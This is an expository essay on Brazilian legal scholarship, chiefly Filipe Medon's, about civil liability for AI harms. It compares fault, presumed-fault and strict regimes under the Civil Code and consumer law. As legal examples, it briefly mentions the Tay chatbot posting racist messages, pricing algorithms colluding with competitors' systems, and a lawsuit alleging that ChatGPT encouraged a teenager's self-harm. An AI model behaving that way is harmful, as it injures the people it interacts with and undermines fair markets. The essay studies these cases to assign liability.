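# Filipe Medon's argument for strict, risk-based civil liability for AI harms

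## Medon's work and the Brazilian rules on compensation for harm

Filipe Medon is a Brazilian scholar of civil law who writes on liability for harm caused by artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Civil liability is the part of private law that determines when one person must compensate another for a loss. Medon asks who should compensate the victim when a system causes harm that its makers did not foresee. He argues that every such system serves some human interest, however autonomous it becomes, and that the people whose interest it serves should bear the risk, often without the victim having to prove fault.

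Medon's master's dissertation, *Inteligência Artificial e danos* ("Artificial intelligence and harm"), written under his full name, Filipe José Medon Affonso (Affonso, 2019), examines at length who should be liable when AI causes harm. He attributes the difficulty to machine learning, in which a system draws its later behavior from data and past experience and can reach results that its developers did not predict. When one of those results injures somebody, those who might have to pay include the producer, the developer, the owner, the user and, on some proposals, the robot itself. Medon also asks whether such harm counts as a defect at all.

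Medon holds a master's degree and a doctorate in civil law from the State University of Rio de Janeiro (UERJ), according to his CyberBRICS biography, *Filipe Medon*. He now teaches civil law at the Rio law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV). The Delphi Forum's speaker profile for an April 2026 session, also titled *Filipe Medon*, also lists him as a researcher at the school's Center for Technology and Society and assistant coordinator of its AI Hub.

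In 2022 Medon sat on the Commission of Jurists, the expert group that Brazil's Senate convened to draft an AI law. Its text became Bill 2338/2023. Because the draft is a collective work, its clauses show what the commission could agree on, which may differ from what Medon would have written alone. He has since defended the bill, calling it the mature fruit of work across disciplines and sectors in *O conceito de inteligência artificial e o direito à imagem*, his slides for the Chamber of Deputies. In September 2025 he lectured on AI regulation at a congress in Belo Horizonte. Borges, Cordeiro and Schwede (2025) edited part of the congress proceedings as *Regulação da inteligência artificial I*.

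### The book and the article of 2020

His main work is the 448-page book *Inteligência Artificial e Responsabilidade Civil* (Medon, 2020), subtitled "autonomy, risks and solidarity". It keeps his dissertation's subtitle and nearly all of its headings, and adds material on the Covid-19 pandemic. Medon uses theories of liability from the civil-law scholars Anderson Schreiber, who supervised the dissertation and wrote the book's presentation, and Gustavo Tepedino, who wrote its preface.

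The first chapter covers what AI is, how machine learning and neural networks work, and in what sense a machine can act autonomously. In the dissertation, Medon calls this autonomy "purely technological" and asks whether it is close enough to human autonomy to justify talk of a robot's legal personality.

In the dissertation's second chapter, which takes up about half of the main text, Medon applies existing law to harm from self-driving cars and from biased algorithms. On self-driving cars, he covers the six levels of driving automation defined by the engineers' association SAE, Germany's early legislation and the ethics of unavoidable collisions, and then spends about forty pages on who is liable for an accident. He cites forecasts that these cars will cut accidents by 80 percent, but also expects them to cause new kinds of harm. The rest of the chapter covers biased algorithms, with examples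 such as credit-scoring systems that discriminate by place of residence, nationality or gender, and the Google Photos feature that labeled Black people as gorillas. Most of this part concerns profiling, automated decisions and the rights to an explanation and a review. Only about the last nineteen pages discuss liability, under a heading in which he calls for a "dual system".

In his dissertation's introduction, Medon doubts that a single liability regime can cover all AI harm, because the appropriate rules depend on the type of system and how autonomous it is. A childcare robot at home, a toy, a production-line machine and a telephone chatbot may each need different treatment. According to the abstract, consumer law applies in general to both cars and biased algorithms, and strict and fault-based rules complement it. For cars, the choice between strict and fault-based liability can depend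 on the "reciprocity of risks", roughly whether the people involved expose each other to the same danger, as two drivers do but a driver and a pedestrian do not.

In the third chapter, Medon turns from current law to possible changes. He starts from solidarity, the idea that society should share the risks of technical progress rather than leave them to whoever gets hurt. He then examines legal personality for robots, compulsory insurance and compensation funds. On legal personality, he cites the American scholar Jack Balkin's warning that dealing with a robot means dealing with the people who deploy it. He finds insurance more promising, though he notes the objection that people who rely on it may take less care.

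Even Medon's own teachers and colleagues disagree about whether Brazil needs new law at all. He cites Tepedino and Rodrigo da Guia Silva for the view that the technology has so far brought new effects on daily life, but the legal solution can stay much as it is. In his own book, Medon allows for both positions by testing the existing rules in the second chapter and looking for supplements to them in the third.

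Medon's article with Chiara Spadaccini de Teffé, a civil-law scholar also trained at UERJ, is narrower and more tentative. In *Responsabilidade civil e regulação de novas tecnologias* (2020), they study company managers who hand decisions over to algorithms. They ask whether liability for AI should require fault and which legal provision it should rest on, and they concede that there are many questions and "few answers and certainties" for now. They expect case-by-case solutions, and they note that liability can push firms toward safer products but can also slow innovation. Medon has since contributed to the second edition of *Inteligência artificial e direito*, a collection edited by Frazão and Caitlin Mulholland. Mulholland had examined his dissertation.

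### What a victim has to prove

To claim damages in Brazil, a victim must show a harm, a causal link between that harm and something for which the defendant is responsible, and a reason to shift the loss to the defendant, which Brazilian lawyers call the criterion of imputation. The usual criterion is fault. Under Article 186 of the Civil Code, a person who intentionally or carelessly violates another's right and causes harm, by act or omission, commits an unlawful act, and Article 927 requires that person to compensate the victim. Article 927 also allows liability without fault in some cases, which is why Marina Silva Oliveira, in the volume edited by Borges and colleagues, contrasts the two articles when she discusses autonomous systems.

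Three regimes differ in how they treat fault. To illustrate all three, suppose a dog gets out of a front yard and bites a passer-by, and nobody can find out how it escaped.

Under fault-based liability (called subjective liability in Brazil), the passer-by has to prove that the owner was careless, for instance that he left a broken latch unrepaired for weeks. She cannot prove this, so she pays her own medical bills. Under presumed fault, the case still depends on whether the owner was careless, but he has to prove that he was not. He will probably lose if there is no evidence about the escape, but he will win if he can show that the gate was locked and the fence was sound. Under strict liability (objective liability), he pays even if he locked the gate and took every other reasonable care.

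Presumed fault shifts the burden of proof about care to the defendant, while strict liability makes his care irrelevant. Brazil has applied both rules to harm caused by animals. The Civil Code of 1916 let an owner escape liability by proving that he had guarded the animal with due care. Article 936 of the current Code, from 2002, dropped that defense and kept only the victim's fault and force majeure, an external event that the owner could not have prevented. Teffé and Medon conclude from this short list of defenses that the liability is strict. They add that an official interpretive statement from the Federal Justice Council also excuses the owner when a third party alone caused the harm. A defendant under strict liability can therefore still win by disputing what caused the harm, but not by proving that he was careful.

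Teffé and Medon consider a dog owner's liability as one model for AI. The person responsible for a system would bear the risk of its unpredictability, much as an owner does for a dog. They report that Paulius Čerka and colleagues reject the comparison because they see algorithmic processes as closer to human reasoning than to animal instinct. This objection has some force against copying the animal rule, but much less against strict liability in general, which Brazilian law also imposes in other fields without any comparison to animals.

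Presumed fault resembles the American doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which Teffé and Medon mention in passing. Under that doctrine, a plaintiff can raise a presumption of negligence by showing that such harm does not ordinarily happen without negligence, that the defendant controlled the object that caused it, and that no other explanation is plausible. The defendant may then rebut the presumption. Some writers want to go further for AI and presume that any harm from a system results from a human failure in design, manufacture, assembly or instructions.

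Even without having to prove fault, the dog's victim must still show that she was hurt and that this dog did it. Teffé and Medon quote Tepedino and Silva, who make the same point about consumer claims, where every supplier in the chain may be liable but a court must still check the remaining requirements. Fernando Noronha, a Brazilian author they cite, describes an "aggravated" form of strict liability that in special cases also drops causation and requires only that the harm be a typical risk of the defendant's activity. Teffé and Medon mention this as a possibility for situations of greater risk but do not adopt it as a general rule. This is sensible, because without a causal link a firm could have to pay for harm that its system had nothing to do with.

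Liability still depends on fault in Teffé and Medon's main example, the company manager. In Brazil, managers are personally liable only if they fail to take the care that an active and honest person takes in running their own affairs. A manager who uses AI must take that care both in choosing the system and in monitoring it, and adopting an algorithm without knowing how it works can breach the duty. But the duty applies to how the manager decides, not to the result, so a manager who chose and supervised the system carefully is not personally liable even if it causes harm. Teffé and Medon defend this limit. They argue that under a harsher rule, managers would avoid reasonable risks and few people would want the job.

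### Full reparation

Under the principle of full reparation, a liable defendant must compensate the victim's whole loss. Article 944 of the Civil Code states this principle by measuring compensation by the extent of the harm, although a judge may reduce the sum where a slight fault caused a grossly disproportionate loss. In his dissertation's abstract, Medon calls the full reparation of harm to the human person the chief command of present-day civil liability, and he means his whole discussion of risk, insurance and funds to serve it.

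The constitutional argument comes from the scholars around him, who read private law through the Constitution of 1988. Article 1 names human dignity as a foundation of the republic, and Article 3 makes a society of solidarity one of its goals. In a passage that Affonso quotes in the dissertation, Tepedino holds that these principles, along with substantive equality, bind both the state and private persons in their dealings with each other. He also argues on practical grounds that judges need broad clauses and principles to fill gaps in the law consistently, because legislators cannot write detailed rules fast enough to keep up with technology.

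Maria Celina Bodin de Moraes, another civil-law scholar whom Medon quotes, applies this to liability. Under the older law, victims bore the loss unless a culprit was found. Liability without fault moves the loss to the person whose activity created the occasion for the harm, who can spread the cost over many others, for example by charging slightly higher prices. She sees this as a real commitment to social solidarity.

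The argument gives good reasons why an unlucky victim should not bear the loss alone, but it is a weaker guide to who should pay instead. Full reparation concerns the amount of compensation, and a successful fault-based claim can satisfy it as well as a strict liability claim can. Solidarity supports sharing the loss, but this could be done through a manufacturer, an insurer or a public fund. Salles and Silva Costa, who also start from solidarity and the limits of individual lawsuits, emphasize collective mechanisms such as insurance. Mulholland also looks to compulsory insurance and compensation funds to secure full compensation for harm from fully autonomous decisions.

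A victim who sues today needs a rule that establishes who can be held liable. Brazilian law offers two main routes to strict liability. The risk clause in Article 927 of the Civil Code covers activities that by their nature create risk for others, and the Consumer Defense Code of 1990 covers defective products and services.

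## Why fault is hard to prove when a system is opaque and unpredictable

A victim who relies on fault must show that a particular person took less care than the situation demanded, and that a careful person would have foreseen that kind of harm. Learning systems make both harder to prove because their results can surprise the people who built them, and often nobody can retrace how a result was produced.

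A conventional program follows rules that a programmer wrote, so a harmful result can usually be traced to a bad instruction or a missing test. A machine learning system may cause harm without any such mistake. Teffé and Medon list unpredictable results among the features of AI that most need attention. A developer accused of negligence can reply that nobody could have guarded against the harm.

A court could still find fault when nobody could have predicted the exact harm, if it asks only whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. One of Teffé and Medon's examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting racist and antisemitic messages within hours of its launch on Twitter. No engineer could have predicted the individual messages, but it was much easier to foresee that a bot talking to strangers online might pick up abusive language.

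Opacity is the harder obstacle to overcome. Barbosa (2024), in *IA, riscos e responsabilidade*, distinguishes three sources. Companies keep their algorithms secret to protect their business, most people could not understand the algorithms anyway, and with deep learning even the programmers cannot explain how the system reached a decision. A court can order disclosure to deal with secrecy and appoint an expert to deal with complexity, but neither step helps much if the developer cannot explain the decision either.

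Many people also contribute to a single system. Teffé and Medon list eight parties who might be liable, including whoever trained the machine. Barbosa adds that a system depends on outside data, later updates and network connections that hackers can exploit, so in most situations nobody can tell which of these caused the harm. A victim who has to prove fault must identify the right defendant and then show what that defendant did wrong, usually from records the defendant holds.

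### The São Paulo voice case

A Brazilian appeal from 2024 illustrates these difficulties. Igor Lott Zeger Belkind, a professional announcer, sued the shopkeepers' association of the Anália Franco shopping mall in São Paulo over an advertisement that he said used his voice without permission. The association had generated the voice with Microsoft Azure, according to *Igor Lott v Shopping Analia Franco* (2025), a case summary that the World Intellectual Property Organization published for a judges' forum.

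The first court dismissed the claim. Mulholland (2026) reports in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso* that the court considered proof that the voice was AI-generated enough to clear the association. The state's appeal court annulled that judgment on October 31, 2024, finding that the first court had denied the announcer a proper chance to prove his case (Tribunal de Justiça de São Paulo, *Apelação Cível nº 1119021-41.2023.8.26.0100*, 2024).

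Medon quoted the court's reasons in his slides for the Chamber of Deputies. The judges reasoned that generative tools draw on existing databases, so their output can plagiarize or violate personality rights, and that the user of the software owes a duty of care and can be liable along with the developer. They thought the repeated lawsuits showed only that the tool produced a voice similar to the announcer's, and did not rule out that it was exactly the same voice. They therefore ordered an expert comparison of the two voices.

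The appeal court sent the case back for evidence without finding the association liable. Mulholland argues that the announcer has practically no ordinary means of proving that recordings of his voice were in the model's training data. An expert can say how closely the two voices match, but a close match does not show how the tool came to produce that voice. Microsoft is better placed to know, but the appeal was against the association alone.

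The case is better evidence of opacity than of any special difficulty in proving fault. If the voice is his, a court could easily find the association careless for using it in an advertisement without checking where it came from. It is harder to establish whether the voice is his, and he would face that question under strict liability too.

### Fault in human choices

Even when a system is opaque, the decisions of the people around it may be well documented. Teffé and Medon hold that company managers may have to answer for their choice of system, for the data they feed it, and for following its proposals uncritically or ignoring them. In their example, a company requires that an algorithm vet its business partners. A manager who signs a contract despite a bad rating could be liable for the harm that follows.

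A manager can thus be at fault for following an AI system's output or for rejecting it, depending on how the decision was made. To assess diligence, Teffé and Medon look at the time the manager gave to the matter, the information gathered, the specialists consulted and the supervision of delegated work. A manager who delegates to AI should make sure that the system is fit for the task and take care over its training, especially when a decision is crucial to the company. Under Article 1,016 of the Civil Code, managers who are at fault are jointly liable to the company and to injured third parties.

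Ana Frazão, a commercial-law scholar whom Teffé and Medon quote, gives the example of pricing algorithms. A company that fails to monitor the results, and so does not prevent its algorithm from colluding with competitors' systems, has breached its duty by not controlling the risk. A claimant could try to prove this from minutes, contracts and test reports without examining the model's inner workings. Frazão also counts adopting an algorithm without knowing how it works as a breach. Taken literally, that would make almost any use of deep learning negligent. Teffé and Medon's advice to learn a system's limits and what it takes into account is easier to follow.

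The same reasoning applies outside companies. At a May 13, 2022 hearing of the Commission of Jurists, the lawyer Gisela Sampaio discussed a doctor who uses an app that recommends treatments (Senado Federal, *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022). The doctor makes the final decision and cannot escape liability by blaming the app. In her view, fault-based liability still suits the doctor, as it does under the Consumer Defense Code's exception for independent professionals.

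These examples limit Medon's argument but do not refute it. Claims about human choices still fail when the victim cannot obtain the relevant records, or when the system caused harm even though everyone chose and supervised it carefully.

### Whether presumed fault would be enough

Presumed fault addresses the problem of missing records because the defendant has to produce them. Barbosa describes a scheme that the European Parliament proposed in October 2020. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, with force majeure as their only defence. Operators of other systems could avoid liability by proving that they had selected a suitable system, monitored it and kept its software up to date, or that somebody had activated it without their knowledge despite reasonable precautions. They could not avoid liability by arguing that the system had acted autonomously.

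According to the Senado Federal transcript of the 2022 hearing, Nelson Rosenvald of the Brazilian Institute for Civil Liability Studies said presumed fault is useful where only an expert investigation can identify a failure. The Commission of Jurists later chose presumed fault for systems outside its high-risk categories.

Suppose a hospital buys a well-tested diagnostic system, tracks its errors and installs every update, and the system then misdiagnoses a patient in a way nobody anticipated. Under presumed fault, the hospital can avoid liability by showing all this, leaving the patient to bear the loss.

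The difficulty of proving fault therefore supports presumed fault about as well as it supports strict liability. To justify strict liability, Medon needs his other argument, that those whose interests a system serves should also bear the harm that care does not prevent. Barbosa also supports strict liability for AI, although she thinks fault has a moral value that lawmakers should not give up lightly. She objects that a purely fault-based scheme assumes people can control the risks of autonomous systems, when in practice they often cannot.

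### The causal link that strict liability still requires

Clara Iglesias Keller, a member of the commission, asked the speakers at the hearing how anyone would prove the effects of opaque technologies under any liability regime. According to the Senado Federal transcript, Caitlin Mulholland answered that causation would be harder to prove than the harm. Sampaio agreed and expected causation to be especially hard to prove where a human action and a system's output together cause one injury. In her view, strict liability makes the causal link even more important, because the claimant no longer has to prove fault.

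Mulholland has since developed the idea of "algorithmic causation", which she describes as a concept still under construction. It refers to the causal relation between the working of an algorithmic system and the harm it produces. Victims often cannot show how the system reached its decision, or who in the chain of development and operation made the difference. She would therefore have courts stop trying to reconstruct the event step by step and consider three other things:

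- how likely it is, statistically, that a system set up in this way produces this category of harm;
- whether the risk was foreseeable when the system was developed or operated;
- how much each developer, supplier or operator contributed.

She connects this with presumed causation, the subject of her 2009 book. In her version, the victim proves the harm and that the defendant created a risk of it. The court then accepts a probable causal link without requiring proof of it, provided that the harm is a typical consequence of the risky activity. Lawyers first used this reasoning when any of several people could have caused an injury and nobody could find out which one did.

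Mulholland mentions an automated credit system that systematically refuses loans to people of a certain ethnic origin. One rejected applicant may never be able to prove why the system refused her, but the figures for thousands of applicants could reveal the pattern and make it probable that her rejection was part of it.

Mulholland's second criterion makes foreseeability part of causation, which brings back one of the problems that made fault hard to prove. A developer could again argue that nobody foresaw the risk. She also finds a promising parallel between AI systems, which work with probabilities, and courts that infer causes from statistics. But a court needs data on how often the harm occurs with and without the system, and the system's own use of probabilities does not provide that data.

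Mulholland's other main example is a 2025 lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him to harm himself. She argues that classical theories of causation don't fit a system that generates text by random sampling, because they assume a deterministic chain of events. Yet a court can ask what effect the messages had without knowing why the system generated them. The harder question is how far anyone else's words can count as the cause of a person's own act, and it would also arise if a human had written the messages.

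A presumption that the defendant cannot rebut would come close to the "aggravated" strict liability that Noronha describes, and could likewise make a firm liable for harm it did not cause. By contrast, where an injury might come from the original programming, a later update or the data that the system collected, Barbosa would hold all those responsible jointly liable, except anyone who proves that the injury did not come from their own risk or breach of duty. This puts the burden of technical opacity on the people who control the system and gives them a reason to keep usable records.

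### Bill 21/2020 and the hearing of May 2022

By contrast, Bill 21/2020 said that fault-based liability should guide the rules for those who develop and operate AI systems, as Anderson Schreiber summarized it at the hearing. The bill made exceptions for consumer relations and the liability of the state, according to the Senado Federal transcript. It was one of three bills that the Commission of Jurists had to rework into a single text.

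The argument for such a clause is that it supports innovation and legal certainty. Developers who are liable only for carelessness can plan and invest accordingly, whereas strict liability exposes them to losses they could not have prevented. Even scholars who favor strict liability take this concern seriously. Teffé and Medon quote a 2019 text in which Mulholland warned that holding firms liable for undiscoverable dangers might make fully autonomous systems not worth the investment. Barbosa adds that lawmakers usually combine strict liability with a cap on compensation, which can leave part of the victim's loss uncovered. That would fall short of the full reparation Medon seeks.

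Medon moderated the panel with Danilo Doneda. In his opening remarks, which the Senado Federal transcript gives in full, he said that the goal must be to combine full reparation for victims, which the constitution requires, with scientific, technological and economic development. He asked whether Brazil needed to legislate on AI liability at all. He also warned against easy answers, because different AIs carry different risks and therefore need different legal solutions.

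Schreiber raised three objections to the clause. First, a statute that only states a preference achieves little, because a later statute would still have to spell it out. Second, if Brazilian law prefers any regime for activities of more than ordinary risk, it is strict liability. Third, a single regime for AI would be a mistake, just as a single rule for every use of medical techniques would be. He argued that AI is an instrument and that the activity it serves should determine who is liable and on what basis. He recalled that while he was supervising Medon's work, attempts at a general answer kept raising further questions, such as how autonomous the car was and whether the victim was a pedestrian or another driver. The third objection applies equally to strict liability for every AI system.

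Mulholland objected that the bill would require victims to prove fault even when AI systems were too opaque to reveal it. Rosenvald answered the argument from legal certainty by saying that the bill itself created uncertainty, because Brazilian lawyers disagree about whether "subjective" liability centers on fault or on the objective breach of a duty, and the bill left open whether fault would be presumed. He also wanted a strict liability regime to reward firms that take exceptional care, so that they would still have a reason to do more than the minimum.

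Medon then asked whether strict liability necessarily discourages innovation. Mulholland replied that people had predicted the same of the Consumer Defense Code in 1990, yet products and services kept developing. Sampaio said that strict liability obviously does not slow innovation. Neither offered figures, and development after 1990 does not show how much there would have been under a different rule. Nobody on the panel defended the bill, so these replies went unchallenged. The criticism that the clause is vague is stronger because it does not depend on a forecast.

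All four speakers opposed the bill's clause, and Schreiber, Mulholland and Sampaio advised the commission to leave liability out of the AI law. Mulholland said including it would be harmful because the risk clause and the Consumer Defense Code already offered mature solutions. The commission wrote a liability chapter anyway. By 2026 Mulholland regretted that Congress had replaced the commission's rules with references to the two codes, because neither code deals with algorithmic causation.

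## The two legal bases: the risk clause and the consumer product rules

The risk clause, at the end of Article 927 of the Brazilian Civil Code, requires compensation "regardless of fault" in cases that a statute specifies, or when "the activity normally carried out by the author of the harm" creates, by its nature, a risk to the rights of others. AI claims depend on the second ground because no Brazilian statute yet specifies strict liability for AI harm.

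A claimant must prove that the defendant habitually carries out an activity that by nature endangers others, that harm occurred, and that the activity caused it. *A Responsabilidade Civil Pelos Danos Causados Por Sistemas Dotados De Inteligência Artificial* (Billwiller, 2024) takes this list from a textbook by Tepedino and two colleagues. The word "normally" in the clause excludes one-off acts, such as borrowing a neighbor's chainsaw for an afternoon. "By its nature" means that the activity must be dangerous even when done properly. The clause therefore does not cover a shop with a wet floor, which is dangerous only because somebody forgot to mop it.

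### Which theory of risk

Brazilian scholars justify liability without fault in different ways. Under the theory of created risk, people are liable because they introduced a danger, whether or not they gained anything from it, while the theory of risk tied to profit (*risco-proveito*) bases liability on the benefit they get from the activity. Integral risk is stricter, since the defendant is liable even where force majeure or the victim's own fault would normally be an excuse. Brazilian courts apply it mainly to environmental damage.

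Suppose a university lab gives away a navigation app for blind people, and the app directs a user into traffic. The lab would be liable under the theory of created risk. Under the theory of risk tied to profit, it would be liable only if "profit" includes benefits such as reputation or data. Under integral risk, the lab would have to pay even if the user had ignored a clear warning.

Teffé and Medon list these theories, along with professional risk, which ties liability to a trade or business. They ask which would suit AI best but do not choose one. Medon hints at a preference in the abstract of his dissertation, where he argues that every system serves some human interest, which must bear the risks "to a greater or lesser extent". This comes closest to risk tied to profit, provided that "interest" covers more than money. It fits poorly with integral risk, which does not come in degrees.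 Billwiller's argument is nearer to created risk. She writes that developers know from the first stage of design that an autonomous system will be unpredictable, so they assume that risk when they decide to put it into circulation.

In a 2015 passage that Teffé and Medon quote in a footnote, Schreiber reads the clause more narrowly, as covering only dangerous activities, meaning those with an elevated degree of risk. His examples include goods that are harmful in themselves, such as explosives, firearms and radioactive material, and methods with great potential for harm, such as handling nuclear energy. He adds that it does not matter whether the defendant is a business or gained anything. On his reading, the university lab would probably escape liability under the clause, but only because giving directions is not dangerous enough. Teffé and Medon neither adopt nor reject this reading.

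### Whether using AI is a risky activity

Most AI would fail Schreiber's test because systems such as spam filters are far less dangerous than explosives, though a surgical robot or a self-driving car might pass. The Federal Justice Council set a lower threshold in its interpretive statement 448, which guides courts but does not bind them. Under the statement, the clause can apply to an activity that is neither defective nor essentially dangerous, as long as it creates a special and distinct risk to others. Judges can assess that risk from statistics, technical evidence and ordinary experience.

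In a passage that Teffé and Medon reproduce, Tepedino and Silva consider recognizing risky activities in the widespread use of AI to be the right solution in principle. But they warn against invoking the idea indiscriminately and ask courts to examine each activity in light of the particular system and its context.

Guilherme Cadorim, Cildo Giolo Junior and José Sérgio Saraiva omit the warning by quoting only the first half of the passage in their chapter of CONPEDI's *Direito, Governança e Novas Tecnologias V* (2026), a volume from Brazil's national council for graduate research in law. They then say that developing and operating AI systems can count as risky activities. The full passage supports a case-by-case inquiry, which also fits Medon's doubt that one regime could cover all AI.

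Forecasts cited by Medon suggest that self-driving cars will cut accidents by 80 percent. If they do, a manufacturer could argue that an activity that reduces danger cannot be risky by nature. The wording of the risk clause gives this argument little support, because liability depends on whether the activity endangers others, regardless of how it compares with the alternatives. A judge who relies on statistics, as statement 448 allows, might still give the comparison some weight.

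Cadorim and his co-authors also object that the clause offers no criteria for telling different AI risks apart or for identifying who is liable in each case. In their example, a home security system starts to treat a resident as an intruder, perhaps after a faulty remote update, and locks him out overnight. The design, the update, the data and the resident's daily use may all have contributed, and the clause does not settle whose activity counts.

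To fill this gap, they turn to the legal theorists Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner, who distinguish three kinds of risk:

- a system makes its own decisions on a user's behalf;
- a person and a system decide together, and nobody can separate their contributions;
- many systems interact, as trading algorithms did in the stock market "flash crash" of 2010.

The CONPEDI chapter concludes that Brazilian courts could already use the risk clause to handle the first kind, that the second kind would need more work by scholars and legislators, and that compensation funds could cover the third.

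The criticism is sound on identifying the defendant but less convincing about the lack of criteria. A general clause deliberately leaves classification to judges, and statement 448 specifies what evidence they should use. Under the proposed remedy, as the chapter summarizes it, the rule for the first kind of risk requires the user to have breached a duty of care. That would bring back much of the inquiry into fault that the risk clause removes.

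### Products, services and bystanders

Under the Consumer Defense Code, a victim does not have to show that an activity is risky. Article 12 makes manufacturers, producers, builders and importers strictly liable for harm from product defects, such as those in design, manufacture or assembly, and from inadequate information about a product's use and risks. Article 14 does the same for services. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people can legitimately expect of it, considering its presentation, its reasonably expected uses and risks, and the time when it entered circulation. Article 17 treats anyone harmed by such a defect as a consumer, so an injured bystander can sue without having bought anything.

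The claimant must prove the harm and show that the product caused it. Under Article 12, paragraph 3, the producer then escapes liability only by proving one of the following:

- it did not put the product on the market;
- the product has no defect;
- the consumer or a third party was exclusively at fault.

Article 14 gives service providers the second and third of these defenses. Sousa (2024), in *Responsabilidade Civil pelo Fato Imprevisível do Sistema de Inteligência Artificial*, treats the list as exhaustive. The supplier therefore has to prove that there was no defect, and the victim of an opaque system does not have to find the error in its software.

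Teffé and Medon report a proposal by the American law professor David Vladeck to presume that an AI was defective if it caused harm. The presumption would change less in Brazil than elsewhere, because the supplier already has to disprove the defect. It would matter if courts made it irrebuttable, because a supplier would then pay even for an accident that no safe product could have avoided.

### Whether an unforeseen output is a defect

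Medon defines a system's autonomy as its ability to make decisions independently of its original programming and of what its developers foresaw (p. 154 of the 2022 printing of his book, cited by Billwiller). If buyers want a system for this autonomy, it is unclear whether an unexpected act is a defect or the product working as intended.

Juliana Campos, who writes on Portuguese product liability, favors the second view for some cases. Teffé and Medon quote her play on words, *não é defeito, é feitio*, roughly "it's not a flaw, that's its character". She argues that a robot with a deep capacity to learn is unpredictable, so an unexpected response may not stem from a failure by the producer. Teffé and Medon also quote three Brazilian scholars, Eduardo Magrani, Priscilla Silva and Rafael Viola, who ask whether a self-taught decision could count as a design defect.

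Sousa answers that harmful unforeseeable behavior can count either as a defect or as an "internal fortuitous event", which is the Brazilian legal term for an unforeseeable event that belongs to the ordinary risks of a business and so does not excuse the business from liability. He deals separately with behavior that stems from a programming failure and from the nature of AI.

Sousa's answer fits the Code better. A product is defective if it is less safe than people could legitimately expect, whether or not its producer made a mistake. Pedestrians expect a car to stop at a crossing, even though they don't expect to predict how it will steer.

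Still, not every harmful output can be a defect, or the supplier's second defense would be meaningless. If a child runs out one meter ahead of a car, the car may hit the child without being defective, even if its last-second swerve surprised its engineers. Courts need a benchmark for judging defects, such as a careful human driver or a comparable system. They must also handle products that change after sale. A supplier might argue that its car was safe when it entered circulation and learned the dangerous behavior later. A claimant can reply that the capacity to learn such behavior was part of the product from the start.

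Medon applies the consumer rules in general to self-driving cars and biased algorithms, which makes sense only if at least some autonomous behavior can be defective. But he does not call every unforeseen output a defect. He leaves that question open in the dissertation's introduction, and the article with Teffé sets out the competing views without settling it.

### Whether development risk excuses the supplier

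Teffé and Medon expect manufacturers and owners of AI systems to argue that, even if a product was unsafe, nobody could have known it. They report that supporters of this defense consider an expectation of safety illegitimate if it goes beyond the most advanced science of the time. Opponents reply that consumers would then bear all the uncertainty of the technology, without knowing the risks or how far science has come.

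The text of the Code favors opponents of a development risk defense. Schreiber notes that the Code, unlike the law of other countries, does not mention development risk, and the defenses in Article 12 do not include it. In 2020 the Superior Court of Justice held a drug maker liable after a Parkinson's medicine led a patient to gamble compulsively. The court treated development risk as a defect that exists from the product's conception, even if nobody can yet detect it.

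Caitlin Mulholland has explored using the same concept as a basis for liability. In a 2019 text that Teffé and Medon quote, she adapts it to cases where:

- an AI system caused the harm;
- nobody could practically have foreseen the harm when programming began;
- the system's autonomous learning produced it;
- no human can explain the decision.

She justifies this by social solidarity, though she worries about the effect on innovation.

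It is also doubtful that AI's unpredictability counts as a development risk. A drug's hidden side effect is unknown when the drug goes on sale, but if Billwiller is right, the developer of a learning system knows from the outset that it may act unexpectedly. The developer may not know which mistake will occur, but that is a weaker excuse than not knowing about the danger. Medon and Teffé do not take a side on development risk.

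### A pedestrian and a self-driving taxi

If a self-driving taxi hit a woman on a marked crossing at night because its software misclassified her dark coat as a shadow, she could sue under either the risk clause or the consumer product rules.

| | Consumer Defense Code | Risk clause |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant | The manufacturer (Article 12) or the taxi service (Article 14) | Whoever habitually carries out the risky activity, such as the taxi operator |
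| What she must prove | Her injury, and that the car or service caused it | Her injury, that the activity caused it, and that the activity is risky by nature |
| Role of a defect | The supplier wins if it proves there was none | None |
| Other defenses | The manufacturer did not put the car on the market; she or a third party was exclusively at fault | She or a third party was exclusively at fault; force majeure from outside the activity |

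Under the Consumer Defense Code, the manufacturer would probably try to prove that the car had no defect. That would be difficult, since people can expect a car to detect somebody on a marked crossing. If a hacker had taken control of the car, the manufacturer could blame a third party, but not if weak security had let the hacker in. If the woman had crossed against the light, her fault might reduce the award, but it would defeat the claim only if it were the sole cause.

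Under the risk clause, she would win even if the car were as safe as anyone could expect, as long as she persuaded the court that running driverless taxis is inherently risky. This claim is easier to make against a commercial fleet operator than against a private owner who was asleep in the back seat, because the owner's trip is harder to describe as a risky activity that he habitually carries out.

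The "reciprocity of risks" in Affonso points to strict liability toward the pedestrian, whereas liability between the owners of two cars that collide could still depend on fault. The fault test works less well when neither owner is driving, because there is no driving to compare. An owner might still be at fault for skipping an update, but otherwise the claim would shift to the manufacturers.

Both routes still require a causal link. Billwiller cites page 311 of the book's 2022 printing for the point that causation problems will probably get worse as autonomous systems connect to one another. If the taxi had relied on a wrong signal from a smart traffic light, the woman would have to prove which system caused the collision, or find a rule under which she didn't have to.

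### Biased algorithms and the dual system

Medon himself sets a limit on pages 308 to 326 of the 2020 edition, where he proposes the "dual system" for biased algorithms. Billwiller uses a similar term, "dualist model", for Brazilian liability law as a whole, in which the general fault rule of Article 186 applies alongside the strict rules. The dissertation's abstract also describes this combination.

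The abstract gives reciprocity of risks as an example of how to choose between liability rules for cars, but it includes no similar test for algorithms. The two codes suggest that fault-based liability would apply when the victim has no consumer claim, the activity is not risky by nature, and no other strict liability rule applies.

A bank customer whose credit score is low because of her neighborhood can rely on Article 14. She would have to persuade the court that a discriminatory score falls short of the "safety" she can expect from a service, a less natural argument than it would be for a car that hits somebody. A job applicant rejected by a hiring algorithm, by contrast, isn't buying anything from the employer, and few judges would consider recruitment a risk comparable to explosives. Unless a court accepted the broader test of statement 448, she would probably have to prove fault.

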